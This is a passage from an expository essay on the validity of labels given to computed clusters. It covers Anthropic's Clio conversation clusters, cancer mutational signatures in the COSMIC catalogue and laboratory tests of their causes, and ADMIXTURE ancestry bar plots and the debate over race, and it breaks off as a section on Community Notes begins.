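Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations whose subjects they knew. They divided a set of broad categories into narrower ones and generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages to fit them. Clio received the chats without the categories and formed its own narrow clusters. It then assigned these clusters to the broad categories, and 94% of the assignments were correct. Random guessing would have achieved 5%, which suggests there were about twenty categories. The test measures Clio against an external criterion and shows that the pipeline as a whole preserves the subject of a conversation.

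The test is less informative about the names, because its score counts only broad categories. A chat about fixing a Python program would still count as correct in a cluster called "Explain programming concepts", as long as both belong under programming. The artificial chats were also easier to group in one respect, because each was generated from a category chosen beforehand. A real user may start with a tax form, complain about a landlord and finish with a poem. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may group conversations badly when they fit no single category, that the model may miss sarcasm or slang, and that a title may be too broad or fail to describe every member of its cluster. The artificial chats cannot show how often these problems occur in real traffic. They also cannot show what Clio misses among uses that nobody thought to include in the test, although finding such uses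 is one of Clio's main purposes.

Intrusion tests can also check clusters of real conversations. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used TopicGPT, another system in which a language model finds the topics, on material that included people's chats with AI companions. Annotators saw five summaries from one topic and one from another, and picked out the odd one in 93.3%, 96.7% and 97.6% of cases over three rounds, compared with about 17% for guessing. This shows that the groups were coherent, but the annotators were not judging the names. To test those, researchers could show people a title with some conversations and ask which ones belong under it. This would be awkward with Clio, which was designed so that people don't have to read users' conversations.

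Anthropic makes an exception for safety work, where a few authorised employees can open the conversations behind a suspicious cluster. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. The company says it takes no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone, and its researchers describe the output as a starting point that needs further validation.

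They also compared Clio's clusters with the company's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. In a cluster titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", the classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues read this as a sign that the classifiers were missing harmful material. This reading had some support, since a Claude model had rated the conversations in such clusters as concerning on average. But if the title described only some of the conversations, the classifiers may have been right not to flag the others. Deciding between these explanations would require reading a sample of the unflagged conversations.

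## Mutational signatures: numbered patterns that acquired causes through use

Cancer researchers analyse tumours with a close relative of the topic model, treating each tumour as a document and 96 kinds of mutation as the vocabulary. They call the resulting patterns mutational signatures, and their labels usually name a cause, such as sunlight or tobacco smoke. These labels are easier to test than "Healthcare" or "Classical MT", because researchers can sometimes expose cells to the supposed cause and see whether the pattern appears.

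### Ninety-six kinds of mutation

DNA consists of two strands of bases, A, C, G and T, with A always opposite T and C always opposite G. Cells collect mutations throughout life through copying errors, radiation, chemicals and faulty repair. In a single base substitution (SBS), one base replaces another. A change from C to T on one strand is also a change from G to A on the other, so researchers describe each substitution from the strand where the original base is C or T. This leaves six types: C>A, C>G, C>T, T>A, T>C and T>G. Researchers also record the base on each side, since many kinds of damage are more common next to particular bases. With four possible bases on each side, each type has 16 contexts, which makes 96 classes in total. The analysis represents each tumour by the number of mutations in each class.

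Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for a few patterns that add up to the counts in every tumour. It approximates the table of counts, V, by the product of two smaller tables:

V ≈ WH

Each column of W is a signature and gives the share of its mutations that fall in each class. H gives the number of mutations that each signature contributed to each tumour. Neither table can contain negative numbers, because no process contributes fewer than zero mutations. In a typical version, the program fills W and H with random positive numbers and adjusts them in turn until the product stops getting closer to V. Here is an example with three classes instead of 96:

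| Class | Tumour 1 | Tumour 2 | Tumour 3 | Signature A | Signature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C>A | 70 | 45 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C>T | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| T>A | 10 | 65 | 120 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The program receives only the three tumour columns. In the solution shown, tumour 1 has 100 mutations from signature A, tumour 3 has 200 from B, and tumour 2 has 50 from A and 100 from B, so tumour 2's C>A count is 50 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.1 = 45. Negative numbers aren't allowed, which rules out most rotations of the kind that affected the raters' axes. But if about nine of tumour 1's mutations came from B, signature A could still be (0.76, 0.19, 0.05) with an equally perfect fit.

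The number of signatures is again a choice, and different programs find different numbers. The consortium behind most of the current reference signatures, the Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes (PCAWG), ran two NMF programs on the same tumours. In tumours with ordinary numbers of mutations, SigProfiler found 31 substitution signatures and SignatureAnalyzer found 35. In the 5.6% of tumours with an extremely high number of mutations, SigProfiler found another 13 and SignatureAnalyzer another 25.

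The consortium also tested both programs on 64,400 artificial tumours built from known signatures. Both recovered the signatures well, and their errors usually came from choosing the wrong number of signatures. For real tumours, the researchers therefore also relied on laboratory evidence, biological plausibility and their own checks on different groups of tumours. This probably made the results more accurate, but it also makes a signature's plausible shape weaker evidence for its label, because plausibility helped determine that shape.

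### A number and a separate cause

The standard catalogue of signatures is *Mutational Signatures* (2026), from COSMIC, the Catalogue Of Somatic Mutations In Cancer. It reached version 3.6 in May 2026. Each signature is named with a code, such as SBS5 or SBS88, whose prefix gives the kind of mutation. SBS stands for changes to a single base, DBS for changes to two neighbouring bases, and ID for small insertions and deletions. The cause appears in a separate field called "proposed aetiology", and newer entries also include a grade for the evidence.

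Because the signatures are numbered, researchers can study a pattern before anyone knows its cause. When COSMIC added SBS91 in version 3.2, it listed the cause as unknown, although researchers had already found the pattern in normal cells of the brain and oesophagus. COSMIC can also keep a number when a larger dataset splits an old signature, by adding letters. Signature 7, which researchers attribute to ultraviolet light, became SBS7a, SBS7b, SBS7c and SBS7d. SBS7a consists mainly of C>T changes after a T, and SBS7b of C>T changes after a C. These two may reflect different chemical products of the same light. If the old signature had been named "sunlight", that name would have applied equally to all four.

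Researchers inferred some causes from patients' histories. They found SBS42 in bile duct cancers among people who had been exposed to solvents called haloalkanes while working at a printing company, and the signature is extremely rare in other cancers. The shared workplace is good evidence that something there was responsible, but by itself it cannot identify a single chemical.

Labels can affect the calculations even when signatures have neutral codes. When the PCAWG researchers used SignatureAnalyzer to estimate how much each signature contributed to each tumour, they allowed SBS4, the "smoking signature", only in cancers of the lung, head and neck. This prevented implausible results, but the estimates can't be used as evidence that SBS4 occurs only in organs exposed to smoke, because the researchers had already excluded it from other cancers. A similar rule for DBS2, a doublet signature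 common in lung cancers, would have hidden a very similar pattern in liver cancers from people with no evidence of exposure to tobacco smoke.

COSMIC also documents the history of its codes better than the history of their proposed causes. *COSMIC_v3.5*, the manual page for a software copy of the catalogue, warns that COSMIC does not version its aetiologies and that those in the copy are no longer updated. Citing version 3.5 therefore identifies the numerical patterns exactly, but a later reader may not be able to tell which cause COSMIC proposed at the time.

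### Sunlight and 78 other suspects

Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, tested many proposed causes in one experiment. They exposed human stem cells to 77 chemicals and drugs and two kinds of radiation, most of them known or suspected carcinogens. The procedure had four main steps:

1. They found a dose of each agent that was toxic to roughly half the cells, and treated a culture with it. For 28 of the chemicals they added liver enzymes from rodents, because many substances damage DNA only after the body has processed them.
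2. They grew new colonies from single treated cells, so that all the cells in a colony shared the mutations of one ancestor.
3. They sequenced the genomes of 324 colonies, including untreated controls, and removed the mutations already present in the original cells.
4. They looked for agents that had added significantly more mutations than the controls had, in a clearly different pattern, and subtracted the control pattern.

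The controls were essential because cells acquire mutations just by growing in a dish. Untreated colonies had about 245 new substitutions each. According to the review *Mutational spectra and mutational signatures*, the pattern in every culture, treated or not, included a component very similar to COSMIC's signature 18, which researchers attribute to reactive oxygen. Without controls, each of the 79 agents might have seemed to cause this component.

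Of the 79 agents, 41 left a substitution signature. Kucab and colleagues counted 53 signatures in all, because they had tested some agents under several conditions. They compared these with COSMIC's patterns by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions and 0 when they share no class of mutation. Simulated sunlight scored 0.94 against the signature from cancers linked to ultraviolet light. Aristolochic acid, a plant poison associated with cancers of the urinary tract, scored 0.99 against the signature from those cancers. Two different signatures in the catalogue of the time typically scored about 0.24, so these are close matches. The review adds that benzo[*a*]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, closely reproduced signature 4.

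This is stronger evidence than any reader's judgement of a word list, because Kucab and colleagues applied the agent themselves and got a pattern that matched one other people had extracted from tumours. But it shows only that the agent can produce the pattern, not that every tumour with the pattern was exposed to the agent. Dibenzo[*a,l*]pyrene, a combustion product unrelated to aristolochic acid, left very similar T>A changes because both chemicals attach to the base A. The full patterns still differed, with T>A making up 83% of the substitutions for aristolochic acid and between 53% and 70% for dibenzo[*a,l*]pyrene and its active form. That difference could be hard to see in a tumour with several signatures and few mutations.

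The absence of a signature is weaker evidence than its presence. Three agents left a signature only when the liver enzymes were present, and another three only when they were absent. Acetaldehyde, which the body makes from alcohol, triggered the cells' DNA damage response but left no detectable pattern, although other experiments have found one. The 38 agents without a substitution signature may therefore include some that cause mutations in people.

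COSMIC has since used these results in its evidence grades. It lists platinum chemotherapy as the cause of DBS5, marks the evidence "Experimental confirmation" and cites Kucab and colleagues. Researchers had already found DBS5 in cancers from patients treated with platinum drugs.

### Colibactin and SBS88

The best example of a label confirmed in the laboratory involves colibactin, a toxin that damages DNA. Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make it using a group of genes called *pks*. In *Mutational signature in colorectal cancer caused by genotoxic pks+ E. coli*, Pleguezuelos-Manzano and colleagues (2020) grew organoids, small hollow balls of human intestinal tissue, and repeatedly injected them with these bacteria over five months. Other organoids received either nearly identical bacteria in which the researchers had disabled colibactin production or only a dye.

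They then sequenced three colonies from each condition. The organoids with colibactin had more mutations, mainly changes from T to another base in the contexts ATA, ATT and TTT. Neither control showed the pattern. The disabled bacteria are the more informative control because they rule out most other effects of living with *E. coli* for five months. Three colonies per condition is a small sample, but the researchers also searched 5,876 human cancer genomes and found the same signature in some, mostly from colorectal cancers.

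The researchers called the pattern SBS-*pks*, after the genes. *Microbiome–Genome Crosstalk in Colorectal Cancer* reports that it closely matched an unusual signature others had already seen in a small share of colorectal cancers. COSMIC gave it the code SBS88, and in version 3.6 attributes it to colibactin and grades the support as "Experimental confirmation". The entry also records a strong preference for the base A three and four positions before the mutation. The 96 classes cover only the bases immediately next to the mutation, so this preference gives researchers an additional way to recognise the signature, as does a matching signature of insertions and deletions, ID18.

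The label can still lead people to claim more than the experiment supports. COSMIC names *E. coli* as the source, but *Enrichment of colibactin-associated mutational signatures in unexplained colorectal polyposis patients* points out that other bacteria, including *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, can carry the *pks* genes. The pattern is therefore evidence of the toxin but doesn't show which species made it.

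Finding the signature in a tumour also does not prove that colibactin caused that cancer. *Increased somatic mutation burdens in normal human cells* reports that SBS88 occurs in the bowel lining of some healthy people, who mostly acquired it in childhood. Evidence for a role in cancer comes from *Geographic and age variations in mutational processes in colorectal cancer* (Díaz-Gay and colleagues, 2025), which extracted signatures from 802 tumours. The colibactin signatures were 3.3 times as common in patients diagnosed before the age of 40 as in those over 70, though this difference could partly reflect other changes between generations. The study links the toxin to cancer more directly through *APC*, a gene often involved in colorectal cancer. In affected tumours, ID18 accounted for about a quarter of the insertions and deletions thought to drive the cancer by damaging that gene.

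### SBS5 and the meaning of "clock-like"

SBS5 has been in COSMIC since the first version and occurs in nearly every tissue researchers examine, yet its cause is uncertain. People often call it "clock-like" because its mutations build up steadily with age. In healthy small intestine, *APOBEC mutagenesis is a common process in normal human small intestine* found a correlation of 0.90 between age and the number of SBS5 mutations, and concluded that the source is probably inside the cell.

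"Clock-like" describes how the number of mutations grows, but readers can easily take it for an explanation. COSMIC's entry for SBS5 in version 3.4 (2023) begins its account of the cause with "Unknown". A table further down the page gives the mutational process as ageing, tobacco smoking and a deficiency in one kind of DNA repair. The listed support is a correlation with age and statistical associations, with no experimental study. Díaz-Gay and colleagues put SBS5 among the signatures associated with known processes, under "clock-like mutational processes", and listed eight others as having unknown causes. Nothing in that grouping is false, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the cause of SBS5 is known.

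Age can't fully explain SBS5, since any process that runs at a steady rate leaves more mutations in older people. Copying errors during cell division are an obvious candidate for the cause. But according to COSMIC, differences in the rate of SBS5 between tissues do not clearly follow the estimated rates of stem cell division, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

SBS5's mutations are spread over many of the 96 classes, which adds to the difficulty because such flat patterns tend to look alike. With four classes, the flat patterns (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, although their largest and smallest values are swapped. The peaked patterns (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05) have a similarity of 0.12. In version 2 of the catalogue, signatures 5 and 16 had a similarity of 0.90. More data reduced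 this to 0.65, which made them much easier to tell apart, but COSMIC still warns that some of SBS16 may be mixed into SBS5. Researchers also have trouble separating SBS5 from SBS40, another flat signature.

SBS5 may not come from a single process. If several processes always increased together with age, NMF could combine them into one signature, much as Swift's factor analysis combined density and price. A laboratory test like the one for colibactin would need a candidate cause that researchers can switch on or off, and they have only partial candidates for SBS5.

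### Patterns from the sequencing process

Some signatures probably come from errors in sequencing or analysis rather than from mutations in cells. Sequencing machines misread bases in characteristic ways, and the programs that identify mutations also make characteristic errors. NMF extracts these error patterns as readily as the effects of sunlight. PCAWG extracted 67 substitution signatures and judged 49 of them likely to be biological. *Single base substitution signatures from COSMIC v3.2*, a guide to a software copy of the catalogue, lists the 18 that COSMIC marked as possible sequencing artefacts: SBS27, SBS43 and SBS45 to SBS60.

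SBS27 is the most instructive of these because it had already been in the catalogue. COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures Version 2* (2015) had 30 signatures, described as "only validated mutational signatures". When the consortium later analysed about ten times as many mutations as any earlier study, it recovered all of them except signature 25. The pattern of signature 27 was therefore found again, but the researchers still decided that it might be an artefact. A machine that makes the same error in every laboratory will produce a reproducible signature. Splitting the sample, as Armstrong and Soelberg recommended, would not reveal such an error, because both halves would contain it.

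Comparing data produced in different ways helps identify artefacts. COSMIC's evidence tables now record whether a signature appears with different sequencing centres and different mutation-finding programs, and whether another technique has confirmed it. These differences still matter in practice. In blood samples from 17,419 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, which company had sequenced the DNA predicted the apparent mutation patterns far better than any other factor researchers examined. COSMIC keeps possible artefacts on its site with a warning, so that anyone who extracts the same pattern again can recognise it.

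### Finding signatures that are absent

Most people who use the catalogue never extract a signature. *Assigning mutational signatures to individual samples and individual somatic mutations with SigProfilerAssignment* explains that extraction generally needs more than 100 tumours. For a single tumour, researchers use refitting, in which a program keeps the catalogue's signatures (W in the equation) fixed and estimates only how many mutations came from each (H).

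Refitting can attribute mutations to a cause that didn't produce them. Suppose the catalogue also contains a flat signature C, with proportions (0.40, 0.25, 0.35), which is the average of A and B in the earlier example. A tumour with 100 mutations from A and 100 from B has the counts (80, 50, 70), and so does a tumour with 200 mutations from C. Both answers fit perfectly, but if A, B and C are labelled "sunlight", "tobacco" and "ageing", the first implies that sunlight and tobacco caused the mutations, and the second implies that ageing did. An exact tie is unlikely with 96 classes, but a near tie is enough to make the cause ambiguous when a tumour has few mutations.

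The number of mutations found in a tumour depends on how much DNA the laboratory reads. A tumour with two mutations per million bases has about 5,600 across the readable genome and 60 in the exome, the small part that codes for proteins. One 350-gene panel used for colorectal cancer covers 1.96 million bases, so it would find about four mutations, too few for any method to divide reliably among dozens of signatures.

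Researchers can reduce the risk by shortening the list, as they did in work with that panel, where they cut the catalogue's 78 substitution signatures to the 18 that others had already found in colorectal cancer. *Landscape of Somatic Alterations in Thai Pediatric Hepatoblastoma*, on a liver cancer of early childhood, used SigProfiler's default settings and fitted tumours to all 86 substitution signatures in version 3.4. A long list gives the program more chances to pick a signature that happens to fit, but it doesn't by itself make the results wrong, because refitting programs have rules against small, implausible contributions. With a short list, the program cannot report a signature in a tissue where nobody has found it before.

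These choices may help explain why studies differ on how common the same signature is. One analysis of targeted sequencing found SBS88 in 7.5% of 5,292 colorectal cancers, while a method designed to recognise colibactin's mutations in whole genomes found those mutations in about 12% of cases. The groups of patients also differed, so the gap isn't a measure of error.

Refitting also has trouble with causes that are missing from the catalogue, because the program can only attribute their mutations to signatures it already has. Researchers are still finding new signatures. *Comprehensive repertoire of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures* (2026), based on 10,983 patients in England, reports 134 signatures across five classes of mutation, 26 of them new to COSMIC. In August 2026 Kazachkova and colleagues published a signature that earlier studies of colorectal cancer had missed.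 AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers Reveal Overlooked Colorectal Cancer DNA Repair Breakdown Fingerprint* (2026) already names a cause in its headline, although the article says the underlying mechanism has yet to be found.

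## Ancestry clusters: one chart, several possible histories

Researchers can expose cells to colibactin and see whether SBS88 appears, but they can't repeat a human population's history as an experiment. Geneticists who study ancestry use a model much like those for topics and signatures. It treats each person's DNA as a mixture of sources. A program estimates the sources and the mixtures together, and the geneticists then usually name the sources after places or peoples. Most readers see only the chart, in which coloured bars seem to show where each person's ancestors lived.

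### From genotypes to coloured bars

The two most popular programs for this work are STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE. *Inference of Population Structure Using Multilocus Genotype Data* (Pritchard, Stephens and Donnelly, 2000) introduced STRUCTURE, and *Fast model-based estimation of ancestry in unrelated individuals* (Alexander, Novembre and Lange, 2009) introduced ADMIXTURE, which is much faster. Both start from genetic markers, which are places in the genome where people differ. Everyone has two copies of each marker, one from each parent, and the variants at a marker are called alleles. The analyst chooses the number of source populations, K. The program then estimates how common each allele is in each source and what share of each person's genome comes from each source.

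For a marker with two alleles, the probability that a given copy in person i is allele 1 is

p(i,j) = Σₖ q(i,k) · f(k,j)

where q(i,k) is the share of person i's genome from source k, and f(k,j) is the frequency of allele 1 at marker j in that source. This is the topic-model formula with people in place of documents. If allele 1 has a frequency of 0.9 in source 1 and 0.1 in source 2, a person with shares of 80% and 20% has p = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The model treats the two copies as independent draws, so this person has two copies of allele 1 with probability 0.74², or about 0.55. ADMIXTURE searches for the shares and frequencies that make the whole table of genotypes most probable. With 1,000 people, 10,000 markers and three sources, it has 33,000 numbers to estimate.

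The usual chart shows each person as a thin vertical bar, divided into K colours in proportion to that person's share of each cluster. The colours are arbitrary, like cluster numbers, and analysts typically name each one after the people who have the most of it. If everyone with an entirely blue bar lives in West Africa, they call blue "West African ancestry".

The name "ancestry" implies a history that the program assumes, rather than one inferred from the data. The model describes K populations, each of which mated at random within itself. For the colours to mean "ancestry" in the usual sense, these populations must also have lived apart long enough to become genetically different, and then mixed recently. Alexander and colleagues call them "postulated" ancestral populations. The program will divide a sample among K sources even if no such populations ever existed.

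Lawson, van Dorp and Falush (2018) explain in *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots* that the history of African Americans comes close to these assumptions. Their ancestry comes mainly from West Africans, whom slave traders brought to the Americas, and European settlers. The two groups probably had minimal genetic contact for tens of thousands of years and then mixed within the last few hundred. When geneticists run STRUCTURE on data from West Africans, Europeans and African Americans, it finds two sources. It assigns nearly all the West Africans' ancestry to one and nearly all the Europeans' to the other. African Americans have an average of 18% from the European source, with large differences between individuals. Genetic differences within Africa and within Europe are small compared with those between the two groups. Here "European ancestry" is a reasonable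 name, supported in part by well-documented history that was not in the program's input, and the share is a reasonably accurate estimate.

### Five clusters and the argument about race

In 2002 the geneticist Noah Rosenberg and six colleagues applied STRUCTURE to 1,056 people from 52 populations, using 377 microsatellites, which are short, highly variable stretches of DNA. At K = 2, one cluster covered Africa, Europe, the Middle East and Central and South Asia, and the other covered East Asia, Oceania and the Americas. At K = 5, the clusters corresponded to Africa; Europe and the parts of Asia south and west of the Himalayas; East Asia; Oceania; and the Americas. At K = 6, the additional cluster consisted largely of the Kalash, an isolated population in Pakistan.

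According to Serre and Pääbo's *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity Within and Among Continents* (2004), many readers took the result as evidence that human genetic diversity falls into discrete groups, and some people saw findings of this kind as genetic support for "races". The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer later used the five-cluster result, and larger studies that followed it, to argue for five human continental populations. The argument has some force because the program had no information about where anyone lived, yet it grouped people largely by continent. Random data would not have sorted people by where they came from, so the meaning of the clusters cannot be a projection like Armstrong and Soelberg's "fascism".

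But the analyst chose the number five. If K = 5 proves that there are five races, K = 6 should make the Kalash a sixth, and Serre and Pääbo thought that this group could hardly be a major subdivision of the human species. *Population Genomics and the Statistical Values of Race* mentions another worldwide study, by Tishkoff and colleagues, in which STRUCTURE identified 14 clusters, and quotes a warning from STRUCTURE's developers that real populations may have no natural "correct" K. Even at K = 5, the clusters don't fully match familiar racial categories. *The risk of biological race* objects that the Eurasian cluster groups Central and South Asians with Europeans, and that it is unclear why they should count as one continental population.

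Serre and Pääbo also objected to the sampling. The 2002 study used a DNA collection that, according to *The bioinformatics of genetic origins*, favoured the most isolated populations possible. If genetic differences grow gradually with distance, sampling only the two ends of a route will make people look like two separate groups. Serre and Pääbo tested this with two small samples and 20 markers. The first sample had 89 people from western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. With K = 2, it produced an African and a non-African cluster, and 83% of the people had at least 85% of their ancestry in one of them. The second sample had 90 people from all over the world, and everyone in it was a nearly equal mixture of the two clusters.

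They then took subsamples of 261 people from the 2002 data, with about five from each population. This time most people were mixtures of clusters, and the proportions changed gradually across Eurasia from west to east. But Serre and Pääbo had also changed the model, as *Re-situations of scientific knowledge* points out. Rosenberg's team had assumed that allele frequencies in different clusters are correlated, as expected from shared descent, and Serre and Pääbo had not. When they tried the correlated model on one of their own subsamples, people again grouped largely by continent. This suggests that the model mattered more than the even sampling.

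Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005) replied to Serre and Pääbo in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design*, using 993 markers and 367,220 runs of STRUCTURE and varying one part of the design at a time. Sample size explained an average of 51% of the variation in how strongly people belonged to a single cluster, and the number of markers explained 45%, but geographic spread explained only 4.5%. More evenly spread samples usually gave slightly stronger clusters, the opposite of what Serre and Pääbo had found with their two samples. The continental clusters reappeared with the additional markers. The sixth cluster still resembled the Kalash cluster in most runs, but in the best-fitting run it divided Native Americans in two.

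The reply also shows how gradual variation and clusters can coexist. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the genetic distance between pairs of populations, F_st, with the distance over land in thousands of kilometres, D, and with whether the route crossed an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara (B = 1 if it did, 0 if not):

F_st = 0.0032 + 0.0049 D + 0.0153 B

Two populations 4,000 km apart have a predicted genetic distance of 0.023 on the same side of a barrier and 0.038 on opposite sides. Crossing a barrier adds about as much genetic distance as another 3,100 km. Geographic distance alone explained 69% of the variation in genetic distance, and adding the barriers raised this to 73%. The clusters thus reflect small jumps in a mostly gradual pattern, and STRUCTURE can detect such jumps when it has enough markers.

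Rosenberg and colleagues stated that their evidence for clusters did not support any particular concept of "biological race". Serre and Pääbo accepted that the program could detect tiny differences between continents, and attributed much of the disagreement to how the two teams presented the data. The 2002 team had estimated that differences between major regions made up only 3–5% of human genetic variation, while Serre and Pääbo cite another estimate from the same data, 9.2%. Both sides' results therefore support a modest label such as "people from this side of the Himalayas". Calling a cluster a race implies that this division matters more than those at other values of K, and nothing in the model's output supports that.

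### Three histories behind one bar plot

Even when everyone agrees on the clusters, a bar with several colours can be misleading. Lawson and colleagues showed this by simulating DNA for 13 populations under three different histories, so that they knew the truth about each. The histories differ in how a population called P2 is related to its neighbours P1, P3 and P4:

| Simulated history | Where P2 came from |
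|---|---|
| Recent admixture | P1, P3 and P4 mixed 15 generations ago and contributed 50%, 35% and 15% |
| Ghost admixture | about half from P1 and half from a "ghost" population that nobody sampled, whose closest relative is P3 |
| Recent bottleneck | P1 and P2 separated recently, and P1 then shrank to a small number of people; P2 is not a mixture |

ADMIXTURE produced almost identical bars for all three histories. P2 appeared to be a mixture of P1, P3 and P4, with more from P3 than from P4. This was true only in the first history, where the estimated shares were roughly right. In the other two, neither P3 nor P4 had contributed to P2.

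The model cannot represent a population missing from the sample, so it uses the nearest substitutes. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 0.6 in the ghost population, 0.7 in P3 and 0.3 in P4. A mixture of three parts P3 to one part P4 also gives 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. If P2 is half P1 and half ghost, the program can describe it as 50% P1, 37.5% P3 and 12.5% P4. Real markers would not all match this well, but the program only has to find the closest available fit. P3 gets a larger share than P4 because it is more closely related to the ghost population, not because it contributed more to P2.

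The bottleneck distorts the result in another way. Allele frequencies change quickly by chance in a small population, which is called genetic drift. Drift made P1 distinctive, so ADMIXTURE gave it its own colour. P2 received some of that colour because it shares part of P1's history, and the program filled in the rest with the colours of P2's next closest relatives. The model includes only ancestry shares and allele frequencies, not population sizes or split dates, so it represents every kind of history as mixing.

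The bars also depend on how many people the researchers recruit from each group. ADMIXTURE would have been more likely to give P2 a separate source if P2 had made up more of the sample. Lawson and colleagues found a real case in a study by Friedlaender and others, who had collected many samples from Melanesia to study relationships there. One analysis kept only the Melanesians, some East Asians and a single European population, the French. For every K from 2 to 9, the French appeared as a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians, and they formed their own cluster only at K = 10. Readers know enough about France to reject this history, but they could miss a similar error in a chart of a population they know little about.

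A single-colour bar can also mislead, because the program describes differences between people. If every member of a group is mixed to the same degree, the program usually adjusts the allele frequencies of the source and shows the group as unmixed. Non-African populations, for example, have a few per cent Neanderthal ancestry, but it does not appear in the chart because everyone in them has about the same amount.

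### Checking what the model fails to predict

Lawson and colleagues wrote a program called badMIXTURE to check whether the history suggested by a bar plot fits the data. It uses information the bars leave out about who resembles whom along each stretch of the genome. Another program, CHROMOPAINTER, finds the people in the sample who are most closely related to a given person at each stretch. That person's "palette" is the proportion of their genome that matches each population.

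If P2 really is a recent mixture, its members should have palettes that are mixtures of the sources' palettes, in the proportions that ADMIXTURE reported. badMIXTURE takes those proportions as correct and finds the source palettes that come closest to

C ≈ AX

where A contains each person's shares, X the unknown palettes of the sources, and C the observed palettes. The least-squares solution is X = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀC. The residuals, C − AX, are the differences between the observed palettes and the predicted ones.

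Suppose the three fitted sources match P2 along 20%, 10% and 10% of the genome. A member of P2 with shares of 50%, 35% and 15% from those sources should then match other members along 0.5 × 20% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.15 × 10% = 15%. If the observed figure is 40%, the residual is 25 percentage points. Random errors would be positive for some people and negative for others, so a positive residual throughout P2 means that its members are more closely related to one another than a recent mixture would allow.

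The simulations showed such a pattern for both false histories and none for the true mixture. If P2 is a recent mixture, its members may, unusually, be less related to one another than to members of P1. At any point in the genome, a member of P2 has the same source as a member of P1 with probability 0.5, but two members of P2 have the same source with probability 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.395. Members of a population with a long history of its own would match one another more often. The check can reject the simple mixture without identifying the true history, because the residuals for the ghost and the bottleneck were similar. Lawson and colleagues had to compare the estimated source palettes to tell those two apart.

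The difference matters for the Ari of Ethiopia, whose blacksmiths are a marginalised occupational group. In ADMIXTURE plots, the Blacksmiths had bars of nearly one colour, while the Cultivators looked mixed. Two teams tentatively concluded that the groups had different origins, and one suggested that the Blacksmiths might descend from people who lived in the area before farming arrived. A third team, led by Lucy van Dorp, found similar bars but tested them with simulations and other methods. It concluded that the two groups had a common origin and that the Blacksmiths had become distinctive through a bottleneck, probably a result of their marginal status. badMIXTURE's residuals are consistent with this account. This shows that the check can detect a known error, but it is not an independent test of the new history, because van Dorp also co-wrote the tutorial, which came three years later.

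The same check can support a label. Basu and colleagues had summarised 19 groups in India with four sources, which they named Ancestral North Indian, Ancestral South Indian, Ancestral Tibeto-Burman and Ancestral Austro-Asiatic. The model fitted badly at first, but most of the error came from recent drift within individual groups. When Lawson and colleagues corrected for this, they found evidence for four distinct components. The Paniya were the only group with an unmixed "Ancestral South Indian" bar, but after the correction, two other groups matched South Indian groups more closely than the Paniya did. The test therefore did not support treating this present-day group as a pure representative of the ancestral population.

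### How geneticists use the labels now

Since 2018, methodological reviews have repeated these warnings, but the old way of naming clusters persists. In *An Overview of Strategies for Detecting Genotype-Phenotype Associations Across Ancestrally Diverse Populations*, Simonin-Wilmer, Orozco-del-Pino and colleagues (2021) advise readers not to overinterpret ancestry estimates as population history. They also ran ADMIXTURE with K = 5 on a public dataset and arranged the bars by people's self-reported ancestry. From the match, they inferred that c1 corresponds to South Asian ancestry, c3 to East Asian, c4 to European and c5 to African. Each name describes the group in which that cluster is most common in the dataset, but the plot doesn't show that c4, for example, was once a separate European population. Keeping the codes, as COSMIC does for signatures, would make this distinction easier to remember.

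The cluster names hardly matter when researchers are looking for genes involved in a disease. They need to avoid markers that are merely common in a group with a high rate of the disease. In one study of asthma in Mexicans that Simonin-Wilmer and colleagues describe, three of 44 markers seemed to be related to the disease, but none of the links remained after the researchers controlled for ancestry. A cluster share can help with this correction even if its label is wrong, because the calculation uses only the number.

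The label matters more in forensic work, where police may want to know where an unidentified person came from. Tvedebrink's *Review of the Forensic Applicability of Biostatistical Methods for Inferring Ancestry* (2022) compares the residual checks to routine checks in simple regression, and warns that unsampled "ghost" populations could easily cause errors in casework. The shares in a STRUCTURE bar must add up to 100%, so someone from a population missing from the reference data will still look like a mixture of those included. Ordinary classifiers have the same problem, since they choose the least unlikely population even when all are very unlikely.

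A method called GenoGeographer instead tests separately whether a DNA profile could plausibly have come from each reference population. It can reject them all, which is like choosing "None of the above" in the survey of topic names. So far it handles only simple mixtures, not people whose parents were themselves of mixed ancestry.

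## The viewpoint score in Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses learned numbers with a disputed name to help decide what people see. Users write short notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other users rate the notes. X publishes a note under its post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. To identify those raters, the system learns one number for each rater and one for each note from the ratings alone. People usually call these numbers political viewpoints.

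The case for Community Notes depends on "viewpoint" being an accurate name for the score. If the score tracks politics, a published note has the support of people with different politics, but if it tracked a preference for long or short notes, a published note would only have pleased both people who like long notes and people who like short ones.

### One formula for every rating

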